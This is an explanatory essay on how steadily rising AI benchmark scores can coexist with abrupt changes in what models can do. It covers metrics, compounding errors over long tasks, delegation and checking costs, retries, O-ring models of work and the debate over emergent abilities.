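# Smooth benchmark trends and sudden changes in what AI can accomplish

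## Scores, scales and thresholds: the terms of the question

AI developers and outside testers track the progress of AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 software problems that human engineers have confirmed to be solvable, and a model's score is the share it solves. Such scores often climb steadily from one model to the next, but what people can get done with the models does not always change at the same pace.

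Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, and its successor of February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 80.8%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose 89 tasks a model carries out by typing commands into a computer, the score rose from 59.8% to 65.4%, according to Anthropic's system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had also been giving models in the series the much larger task of writing a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini reported that Opus 4.5 could produce a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Opus 4.6 produced one that builds the Linux kernel for three types of processor.

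Sixteen copies of the model worked in parallel for two weeks to write the compiler, at a cost of just under $20,000. It still relies on an existing compiler for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Carlini also wrote new software to run the copies side by side, so part of the change may come from that software. Some benchmark scores did jump. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about patterns in grids, Opus 4.6 scored 68.8%, up from 37.6% for Opus 4.5. But a customer who looked only at the two coding benchmarks would hardly have guessed that a working compiler for Linux was now within reach. Do steady scores hide jumps of this kind, and if so, when, and how could anyone tell?

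### Three things that can jump

"Jump" can refer to a change in a model's underlying ability, its reported score, or what people can do with the model. Any one of these can jump without the other two changing.

Scores sometimes change even though the model hasn't. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found faults in 28 of its 89 tasks. In one task, the test required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instructions never mentioned. After the repairs, some scores rose by more than ten percentage points. Scores also vary by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they picked. A reported gain of two or three points may therefore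 be noise.

Models can differ greatly in ability and still get the same score. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) re-ran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks whose tests measure a quantity, compare it with a limit and then discard it. Three models passed the portfolio-optimization task every time, but one reached a median speedup of 10.9 times and the other two reached 1.3 times. If a developer replaced one of the other two with the first, the score on that task would not change, and a user who needed only a pass would not notice a difference.

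What people can do with AI may also change long after the models improve. Gregory Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, suggests that earlier models may already have been good enough to transform programming, and that products and working habits took time to catch up. Such changes depend heavily on the usefulness threshold, the success rate above which a task is worth handing to a model. This threshold depends on how serious a failure would be and how easily someone can check the work, so a better checking tool can lower it while the model stays the same. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes a "Claude Code moment", named after Anthropic's coding tool, when AI became able to make a reasonable attempt at almost any coding task. Epoch guesses that adoption will rise again once AI can operate ordinary computer programs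 quickly and reliably, but it cannot say how quickly or how reliably.

Scores can also climb while users see little benefit. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that a single failure can severely limit an AI system's practical value even as its overall score rises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a system whose code worked, but people had to substantially improve its documentation, formatting and quality before it could be used in a real project.

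### Metrics, agents and reliability

A metric is the rule that turns a model's outputs into a number, and two metrics can give very different pictures of the same runs. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 22. That is a gain of six steps, but a metric that counts only finished attacks would show a rise from zero to three in ten attempts, because no earlier model had reached the end. The Decoder later reported six out of ten for a newer version of the same model.

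According to the metric-artifact critique, many apparent jumps come from all-or-nothing metrics, such as the number of completed attacks, and disappear under gradual ones. A network's owner may still reasonably care about completed attacks. But AISI's network had no active defenders, so the result there does not carry over to a well-guarded company.

The attacker in that simulation was an agent, a model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent does so with little or no human oversight. A model that opens a shop's website, fills a basket and pays is an agent, but a chatbot that suggests a recipe is not. An agent needs a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, and any score depends on both. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex got 57.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0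 in one harness and 64.7% in another. Opus 4.6 got 55.1% at its low effort setting and 65.4% at the maximum. Buchanan and colleagues found that a longer time limit closed a gap of 20 points between harnesses running GPT-5.4. Researchers use the term elicitation for getting more out of a fixed model by means like these.

Reliability is the probability that a model succeeds on a given task each time someone asks. An average score can hide differences in reliability. Suppose one model always solves half the tasks in a benchmark and never solves the rest, while another solves every task on half its attempts. Both score 50%, but a manager could safely hand over work only to the first, and only the tasks it always solves. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference as consistency, the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where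 p is the success rate on a task. The first model's consistency is 1 and the second's is 0. They use "reliability" more broadly, to include robustness to disturbances and a model's ability to predict its own failures. Across 15 models released over two years, they found that reliability in this broader sense improved much less than accuracy.

Some metrics are designed not to measure reliability. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of Cybench, a set of security exercises, where an exercise counted as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten would pass such an exercise about 96% of the time, since 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96 if the attempts are independent. That may be enough for an attacker who can retry freely, but a bank could not rely on such a model to handle its payments.

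### Why scores are S-shaped

A percentage score has a floor and a ceiling, and it barely reflects progress near either one. A model that improves but still fails a benchmark's easiest task gets no credit for the improvement. Once its ability reaches the range of difficulty where most of the tasks lie, each further gain lets it solve many more of them, and the score climbs fast. The climb slows when only the few hardest tasks remain, so the score plotted over time forms an S-shaped curve. The curve is steeper when the designer chooses tasks of more similar difficulty, and nearly vertical when the tasks are almost equally difficult.

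Dong and colleagues produced both flat ends by scoring one set of runs on ALE-Bench, a collection of 40 programming contests, against different pass marks. When the pass mark was the contest winner's result, 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every contest. When it was the median human's result, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests and the ten best models were statistically indistinguishable.

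Real benchmarks pass through the same stages. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The earlier scores of zero didn't show how close the older models were to succeeding. Epoch AI counts GPQA, a long-lived test of graduate-level science, among the benchmarks that models have now saturated. Scores can also level off below 100%. Today's ten best agents on SWE-bench Verified all score between 76% and 80%, although together they solve 91% of the problems. Dong and colleagues found that stricter tests reject 17.7% of the typical agent's solutions that had passed the official tests, an error far larger than the gaps between agents with adjacent scores. The flat score from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is therefore weak evidence that coding ability didn't change.

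A common way to straighten an S-shaped curve is to convert the probability of success, p, to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A 50% chance gives 0, a 90% chance gives 2.2 and a 99% chance gives 4.6. In log-odds, then, the rise from 50% to 90% is about as large as the rise from 90% to 99%.

A hypothetical series of seven models shows how much the choice of scale matters. The models come out three months apart, and each attempts the same task many times.

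| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of success | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Success rate | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| Average attempts per failure | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 8.4 | 56 | 404 |

The same models' progress looks different on three graphs. On a graph of log-odds, the series is a straight line, so progress looks smooth. On a graph of success rates, it stays near 0%, rises from 12% to 88% in six months, and then levels off near 100%. A graph of attempts per failure is nearly flat until the fifth model and then rises steeply.

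### Whether scores have units

Lewis argues that none of the three graphs is the true picture of AI ability, because the scores have no natural units. The argument depends on the differences between kinds of scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like places in a race. An interval scale has equal steps, like degrees Celsius, and a ratio scale also has a true zero, like length. Claiming that progress is speeding up requires at least an interval scale, and claiming that one model is twice as capable as another requires a ratio scale.

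A benchmark score meets both conditions as long as it describes only the benchmark, since 20% means twice as many solved tasks as 10%. Problems arise when the score is used to measure ability. If one pupil gets six out of ten in a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but it doesn't follow that the first is 50% better. The value of a point also varies along the scale. Lewis suggests that for an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent may be all that matters, while for a system that makes scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero could transform the world.

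The same objection applies to log-odds. They treat the step from 27% to 50% as one unit and the step from 27% to 88% as three, but those units are equal because of the curve the analyst chose. Lewis notes that in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one number, a straight line with its ends cut off fits about as well as the usual S-curve. Even a perfect fit would only give units of success at answering benchmark questions, and would not show how those units convert into ability at the work the benchmark is meant to represent. Benchmarks also change between versions. Terminal-Bench dropped saturated tasks and reset its time and memory limits for version 4.0, so a point in that version is not equivalent to a point in version 3.0.

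If Lewis is right, "smooth" and "abrupt" describe a series as plotted on a particular axis, and the shape of a score curve cannot by itself settle whether ability jumped. But as Lewis grants, any rescaling that keeps higher scores higher also preserves the ranking of the models. Rankings also hold up fairly well when the benchmark changes. On the repaired Terminal-Bench, 19 agents ranked in nearly the same order as on the faulty one, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. That is reassuring for models far apart in the ranking, but much less so for neighbours. When Dong and colleagues applied the stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified, 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs swapped places, about as many as when they deleted the same share of passes at random.

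Rescaling also leaves dates unchanged. On all three graphs, the fourth model in the invented series is the first to reach a 50% success rate, and stretching the axis cannot change that. We can therefore say when a model first completed a named task at least half the time, even though there may be no answer to whether ability leapt that year.

Another reply is that some units, such as hours of skilled human work and money, mean something in themselves. Hours of work are the basis of the time horizon, the length of task at which a model is predicted to succeed with a stated probability. Lewis considers money the least bad measure available, since what customers will pay for an upgrade shows what it is worth to them. Neither unit measures ability directly. People need disproportionately longer as tasks get harder for them, so Lewis thinks an exponential rise in hours could reflect a steady rise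 in skill. Revenue can also be a poor basis for forecasts. A commenter on Lewis's essay calculated that, if the current trend continued, Anthropic would earn as much as the rest of the world economy in about three years.

Dong and colleagues narrow the choice of scale for measurable quantities such as running time by imposing two requirements. The score should not depend on whether time is measured in seconds or minutes, and credit should add up when improvements combine, so that doubling a program's speed and then tripling it earns the credit for doubling plus the credit for tripling. If f(x) is the credit for making a program x times faster, then f(xy) = f(x) + f(y), and the only continuous solutions are f(x) = k log x. The second requirement is still a choice. Someone who rents a computer by the hour cares about hours saved, and the second halving of a program's running time saves half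 as many hours as the first.

### What the answer means for a theft

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A thief who takes them from the leading developer gains at most that developer's lead, which is the time a rival would need to reach the same capability on its own. What the thief can do in that time depends on whether the model has passed a capability threshold, a level of ability that allows some consequential act that weaker models don't. Anthropic, for instance, defines one threshold as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the marks set for shorter tasks, but none of the 16 employees Anthropic surveyed thought it could do this. Some thought it might be able to with much better supporting software.

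If models gradually become more useful as they approach such thresholds, a model theft in June is only somewhat worse than one in May. But if a single release can cross a threshold, a theft just after that release may do far more harm than one just before it, and defenders who watch a smooth score curve may get no warning of when the crossing will happen.

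## Theory: how steady improvement can produce a sudden change in results

A model that improves steadily at each part of a job can go quickly from rarely finishing the job to usually finishing it. This is partly because small gains on each step multiply together when every step has to succeed. The rest of the explanation is how people use the model. They decide whether to give it a task, whether to check the result, how often to let it try again, and which parts of the job to do themselves.

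### Long chains of steps

Suppose a job has n steps that must all succeed, and a model succeeds at each one independently with probability p. It then finishes the job with probability pⁿ. On a 20-step job, the model finishes about 12% of the time at p = 0.90, 36% at 0.95, 82% at 0.99 and 90% at 0.995. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 would therefore add nine points to the score on a test of single steps, but about 70 points to the share of jobs completed. A metric that accepts a long answer only if every character is right has the same effect, with each character acting as a step.

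Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, invert the formula to find how long a job a model can finish with a given probability s. The length is ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the success rate per step. For a 50% chance of success, it is 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 138 at p = 0.995, so halving the error rate doubles the length. If the length doubles with each new model, starting from one step, the success rates per step are 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. Someone who saw only those scores would think progress was slowing to a stop, though the sixth model can handle jobs 32 times as long as the first could.

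However, a longer chain of steps delays the rise in success over time without making it sharper. Suppose the error rate per step halves every six months. Success on a 20-step job then takes a little over four halvings, or more than two years, to rise from 10% to 90%. Success on a 2,000-step job takes about as long to rise by the same amount, but starts rising six or seven halvings later. Compounding produces a jump within months only if the error rate itself falls fast, for instance because a single release cuts it from 5% to 1%.

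The formula also assumes that the error rate stays constant through the job. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99, then supplied one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. By the 15th turn, even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. With a constant success rate of 99% per turn, that would not have happened until turn 69.

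Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on, plausibly because the context was getting longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues gave models made-up histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy had dropped somewhat by then even when the history had no errors, so length mattered, and it dropped further with each increase in the share of errors. Length had little effect on very large models, but their own earlier errors still lowered their accuracy, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

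When a task requires every step to be right, self-conditioning makes no difference to the final result, because the first error has already ruined it. It matters when a model could still recover. If a model gets 95% of steps right and notices and repairs four in five of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step is 99%, and it completes 82% of 20-step jobs instead of 36%. Getting better only at catching its own errors can therefore greatly increase the share of jobs a model completes. A model that repeats its errors loses that advantage. The researchers judged that between 20% and 48% of annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks looked like self-conditioning, though they caution that such judgements are subjective.

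They also measured how many additions a model could carry out in one go with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, these lengths correspond to success rates per step of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8%. These differences are too small to detect with a single-step test of ordinary size. Most paid work is very different from adding up numbers, since there may be several good routes to a result and some mistakes are easy to undo.

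### When it pays to delegate

People may suddenly start using a model for a task even if its success rate on the whole task rises slowly. Suppose a company can pay a person h = $100 to do a task, or run an agent for a = $5 and pay someone v = $30 to check the result. Suppose also that the check catches every failure, and that a person then does the failed task from scratch. Delegating then costs a + v + (1 − p)h on average, where p is now the agent's success rate on the whole task. This is cheaper than paying a person from the start when p > (a + v)/h, which is 35% in this example.

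Without a check, the company saves $30 but pays for unnoticed failures. If each failure costs F = $2,000, the average cost is a + (1 − p)F, and the agent is cheaper than the person when p > 1 − (h − a)/F, or about 95%. The table gives the average cost per task.

| Agent's success rate | 30% | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person does the task | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
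| Agent with a check | $105 | $85 | $45 | $40 | $36 | $35 |
| Agent without a check | $1,405 | $1,005 | $205 | $105 | $25 | $7 |

A company that can check the work should still do so when p is 95%, since checked work then costs only $40. Dropping the check saves money once (1 − p)(F − h) is less than v, at a p of about 98.4%.

Costs do not jump at any of these thresholds. At a success rate of 36%, for example, the company saves only one dollar per task. But who does the work changes abruptly. Just below 98.4%, the company spends about $32 per task on people who check and redo the agent's work. Just above it, the company stops spending that money but expects to lose the same amount from unnoticed failures.

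In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI applied the same rule to real figures. It collected tasks from 44 occupations and asked experts to compare models' work with that of professionals. For the 220 tasks released publicly, a professional's work cost $361 on average and reviewing a model's work cost $86, so trying a model first saves money if its work wins more than about 24% of the comparisons. GPT-4o won 12.5%, so using it would have raised costs. The later o4-mini won 29.1%, which is above the threshold, but using it would have lowered costs by only about 6%.

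Reviewing results also limits how much faster the work can get, and that limit disappears once the reviews stop. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates from the GDPval data that if experts review every result, GPT-5 could speed up the work at most 3.6 times, even if it never failed.

Whether checking stops suddenly or gradually depends on whether it can be done in part. In the example above, a check is all-or-nothing and costs $30. Lijo instead models a reviewer who can stop at any minute. Finding a defect that is there takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it causes 600 minutes of trouble. The ideal reviewing time then shrinks by about 11.5 minutes for each tenfold fall in the error rate, and reaches zero when 0.85% of drafts are defective. Until then, a better model makes the work faster but no more accurate, because the reviewer checks less as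 drafts improve, and about 0.85% of results still go out with a defect.

In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), by contrast, the benefit of delegating rises in proportion to the share of work delegated. The best share is therefore all or nothing, and a tiny change in the model or the worker can switch it from one to the other. Lijo's experiment found a similar switch in checking. An AI reviewer compared AI-written briefs with company filings and was told how often the writer made mistakes. It checked more when the error rate was higher, but it switched between checking and not checking instead of adjusting gradually. When Lijo told it that the writer's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The experiment used a single AI model as the reviewer, so it is weak evidence about people.

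Huang and colleagues also point out that workers and employers may want different amounts of checking. In the example above, an employee who did all the checking and redoing but bore only $500 of the $2,000 loss would stop checking at 92.5%. Careless work could then spread well before the agent was good enough to justify skipping the checks.

### Trying again

If software can recognise a correct result with little computation, an unreliable model can keep trying, as in the Cybench exercises with their 30 attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Over 50 attempts, that chance is 92% for a model with p = 5%, 39% for one with p = 1%, and only 5% for one with p = 0.1%. A benchmark that allows one attempt per task would show little difference between these models.

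Retries help even more when each step is checked. A model that gets 90% of steps right completes a 20-step job about 12% of the time. With three attempts at the whole job, it succeeds at least once 32% of the time. If it can instead attempt each step up to three times, with a reliable check after each attempt, it gets 99.9% of steps right and completes the job 98% of the time. Engineers can therefore make a system that usually fails work most of the time by adding such checks to the software around the model, without changing the model itself.

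All these figures assume that each attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of the task or earlier failures. In practice, attempts at the same task tend to fail together. In Iyengar's *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard for it, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer 96% of the time. Calculated from its success rates on the individual problems, the figure is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a different model helps less than one might hope, because the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on the same problems have a correlation of 0.80.

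The check can also accept wrong answers. Suppose a model is right 5% of the time, and a test accepts every right answer and 2% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 attempts, the test accepts 50 right answers and 19 wrong ones. An accepted answer is therefore right only about 72% of the time, and making more attempts doesn't change that. If the model were right 20% of the time, about 93% of accepted answers would be right. A better model therefore needs fewer attempts, and its accepted answers are more likely to be right.

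In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the share of problems with at least one correct answer eventually passed 95% as the number of attempts grew, but the usual methods of picking out the correct answer stopped improving before 100 attempts. Asking more AI judges does not reliably solve this, since Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight judges.

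*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested the same problem on short programming exercises. Models could retry until they passed a basic set of tests, and a more thorough set then checked whether the code worked. Weaker models more often passed the basic tests with faulty code, and some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When faulty code carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for a weak model it could be zero.

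Programs that check formal proofs are the main exception, because they do not accept false proofs. We should therefore expect retries to produce the most abrupt changes in fields with checks of that quality, and much less abrupt ones where a person has to judge each result. By GDPval's figures, each attempt requires an $86 review, and retrying GPT-4o until it succeeded would have cost nearly twice as much as paying a professional to do the task.

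### The weakest part of a job

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model of work in which one badly done task ruins the whole result. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, the value of the output depends on the product of the qualities of all the tasks, not their sum. The essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a cook who follows most of a recipe.

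If a job has six tasks and its overall quality is the product of the quality of each, a person who achieves 0.9 on every task gets a total of 0.53. A model that achieves 0.99 on five tasks but only 0.3 on the sixth gets 0.29. Making the model perfect at the first five would raise its total only to 0.30, while raising the sixth to 0.99 would bring it to 0.94, well past the person. Doubling any factor doubles the product, so the weak task matters most only because it has the most room to improve.

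But the person and the AI model can also share the job. *On Jaggedness* (2026) describes an O-ring model in which each task goes to whichever of the two does it better. In the example, the AI model would do five tasks and the person the sixth, for a total of 0.86. Most of the gain then comes before the AI model masters its worst task, which raises the total only to 0.94. This requires work that is easy to divide. Some jobs have tasks that are too interdependent to split, and an employer who must give the whole job to either the person or the AI model will see no change until the AI model's total passes 0.53, and then a large one.

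When a person and an AI share a job, the person's time still limits how many jobs get done. If a job has ten one-hour tasks, automating the first cuts the person's time from ten hours to nine. Automating the ninth cuts it from two hours to one, which doubles the number of jobs the person can handle. Automating the last removes the limit, so the number of jobs can grow with the supply of computers, even though the quality of each job may barely change.

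Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that people do the remaining tasks better when they have more time for them. Suppose a worker has ten hours for two tasks, the quality of each task is a tenth of the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the two qualities. Spending five hours on each gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine does one task at quality 0.3, the worker can do the other at quality 1, and output rises to 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, so the machine is worth using even though the worker did that task better. Automating the second task is much harder, because the machine now has to match a worker who gives it their full attention. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, several tasks can be automated at once even when machines improve smoothly, and workers' income can rise while they still do the bottleneck tasks.

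Checking can also make neighbouring steps depend on each other. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), a firm can have AI carry out several steps in a row and a worker check only the last. If the result is wrong, the AI repeats all the steps. In one example, a worker takes 6 units of time to do a hard step and 8 to do an easy one. Checking the AI's work on the easy step takes 4 units per attempt. The AI's success rate is α on the easy step and α¹¹ on the hard one, where α is its general quality.

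While α is below 0.5, the firm does everything by hand, at a cost of 14 units. From 0.5 to about 0.92, it gives the AI only the easy step, and the cost falls slowly to about 10.3. Above 0.92, it gives the AI both steps, with a single check at the end, and the cost falls to 4 as α approaches 1. This last range of α is less than a fifth as long as the previous one, but the cost falls by more than one and a half times as much. As with the delegation thresholds, the cost never jumps, but the division of labour changes abruptly, and each improvement in the AI then lowers the cost by more than it did before.

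### What smooths the change

These mechanisms act on single tasks or firms, while benchmarks and economic statistics combine results from many tasks or firms. The next table shows the chance of completing jobs of four lengths, and the average if all four are equally common.

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 80 steps | 320 steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
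| 95% | 77% | 36% | 2% | 0% | 29% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 45% | 4% | 56% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 67% | 20% | 69% |
| 99.9% | 100% | 98% | 92% | 73% | 91% |

When the success rate per step rises from 95% to 99%, the average success rate across jobs nearly doubles, but the 80-step job goes from almost certain failure to nearly an even chance of success. A benchmark that includes jobs of many lengths reports the average, which can rise steadily even when success on every job changes rapidly, because the changes come at different times. For a user who cares about one kind of job, only one column of the table applies.

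Thresholds for use vary in the same way. If they were spread evenly from 35% to 95%, each ten-point gain in reliability would make AI usable for about another sixth of all tasks. If they were all 85%, every task would become usable at once when a model reached that level. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) derives the share of tasks for which people prefer an agent to a chatbot from the spread of failure costs. Suppose the agent costs $10 more in time and trouble but succeeds five percentage points more often. It is then worth using wherever a failure costs at least $200. If its advantage grows to ten points, that figure falls to $100. The resulting increase in use depends on how many tasks have failure costs between $100 and $200. Here the tasks with the highest failure costs switch first, whereas in the earlier example a high cost of failure delayed unchecked delegation because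 the alternative was a dependable person.

People can also step in partway through a job, so *READY or Not* (2026) treats reliability and cost as properties of the people and the agent together, under a given policy for when someone intervenes. In the earlier example of a 20-step job, a model that gets 95% of steps right needs on average 2.8 full runs, or 56 steps, to produce a correct result if someone checks the work only at the end. If a person checks after every five steps and sends back only the faulty block, the model needs about 26 steps, with five checks instead of three. This makes a mediocre model usable. At 99% per step, the extra checks save only about three steps, so the firm has good reason to drop them. Human help thus spreads the gains over a longer period, but firms can withdraw it abruptly.

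Adoption takes time as well. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity, aircraft and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because rules, habits and procedures had to change. Being cautious also takes effort. In Lijo's example, a firm would need to audit 352 drafts and find no defects before it could be 95% confident that checking was no longer worthwhile. A lone user who needs no one's permission and has little to lose from mistakes can skip all this, so the smoothing is weakest for such users.

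### Which tasks are chains, and where the thresholds lie

This arithmetic doesn't show which real tasks behave like chains. A model could succeed on 36% of 20-step jobs because it gets each step right 95% of the time, or because it always completes 36% of the jobs and lacks a skill that the rest require. Making fewer mistakes would help the first model, while the second could improve suddenly when it gains the missing skill. Repeated attempts can distinguish the two, because after three tries at each job, the first model will have completed 74% of the jobs and the second still 36%.

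Some evidence suggests that people use AI for chains of consecutive steps. Demirer and colleagues combined records of which work tasks people give to AI with descriptions of the order in which those tasks occur. Steps done by AI were next to each other far more often than expected by chance, and among similar steps, AI was more likely to do those whose neighbours it also did. Firms used AI for fewer of the suitable steps when those steps were scattered. The task order came from a language model in one dataset and from business processes documented by practitioners in the other, but the results agreed. The findings fit the theory that shared checks link steps together. They do not show how often one failed step ruins the result, or how close any firm is to its next reorganisation.

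In GDPval, models won less often on tasks that took professionals longer. This pattern would appear if errors compounded over the course of a task, but also if longer tasks were harder at every step.

The thresholds are even harder to observe, because they depend on the cost of failures that nobody has yet noticed. When experts reviewed the GDPval tasks that GPT-5 had lost to a professional, they rated roughly 3% of the failures as catastrophic. If catastrophic failures cost $50,000 each and the rest cost $500, the average is close to the $2,000 in the example above. If the catastrophic share were 6%, the average would be about $3,500, and the success rate at which checking stops being worthwhile would rise from 98.4% to 99.1%. The firm could then tolerate only a little over half as many failures, and it would have to find many failures and estimate their costs to know which threshold applied.

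## Experiments on emergent abilities: real jumps or effects of the metric

Steady improvement in a model can lead to a sudden change in results, either because small gains compound over the steps of a task or because the model becomes good enough to use. Since 2020, when OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 in eight sizes, researchers have argued about whether the models themselves also change suddenly.

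### Jumps in early large language models

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. In the first phase of training, called pre-training, it learns from a vast body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Pre-training loss falls along smooth, predictable curves as developers add data, computing power or parameters (the model's individual weights).

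Results on particular tasks can look very different. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports how often each size of the model correctly added two two-digit numbers after seeing 50 worked examples.

| Parameters | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 2.0% | 4.1% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 8.9% | 11.9% | 55.5% | 100% |
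| Log-odds | −3.9 | −3.2 | −3.3 | −3.1 | −2.3 | −2.0 | 0.2 | – |

Accuracy on the sums reached only 12% as model size increased 54-fold, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, then rose to 56% when size roughly doubled to 13 billion. The log-odds also rose more in that doubling (2.2) than over the entire earlier increase (1.9), so the percentage scale does not explain the jump. However, accuracy also depended heavily on the prompt. The 13B model got 15% of the sums right with no worked example and 73% with one.

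In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of abilities they called emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them, larger models have them, and nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Much of their evidence came from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks. On its arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero below 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so below 68 billion.

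Two of the researchers also sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. By their count, scores stayed near chance and then jumped on 67 tasks, rose smoothly on 58 and never rose above chance on 45. The other 40 fit none of these patterns. The tasks that no model could yet do included Sudoku and Python programming challenges. There was no clear pattern in which kinds of task showed jumps, though mathematical tasks showed them less often than most.

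The model size at which an ability appeared also varied. On 14 tasks, Google's PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may explain the difference.

Early results suggested that models were improving smoothly beneath the apparent jumps in ability. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) describes an experiment that asked GPT-3 models of different sizes to name the first and second presidents of the United States. The loss on the correct answers fell smoothly as the models grew. But tiny models gave the right names almost no probability, larger ones mostly answered "George Washington" to both questions, and only the largest told the two questions apart. The BIG-bench team also found that loss kept improving on tasks where accuracy was flat, and suggested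 that the metric might partly explain the jumps.

### The metric-artifact critique

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that suggestion into a theory with testable predictions. They assume that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, for instance as the power law (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative. The loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability of getting one token right, so p = exp(−(N/c)^α).

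Suppose the answer has L tokens, and the metric gives credit only if all of them are right. If errors are independent, accuracy is pᴸ, as for a chain of steps. A more gradual metric is token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct the answer, which is roughly L(1 − p). The next table gives an example for a five-token answer, with illustrative values of c = 1 billion and α = −0.5.

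| Parameters | 0.1B | 1B | 10B | 100B | 1,000B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 3.16 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| One token right | 4% | 37% | 73% | 90% | 97% |
| All five right | 0% | 0.7% | 21% | 61% | 85% |
| Wrong tokens per answer | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

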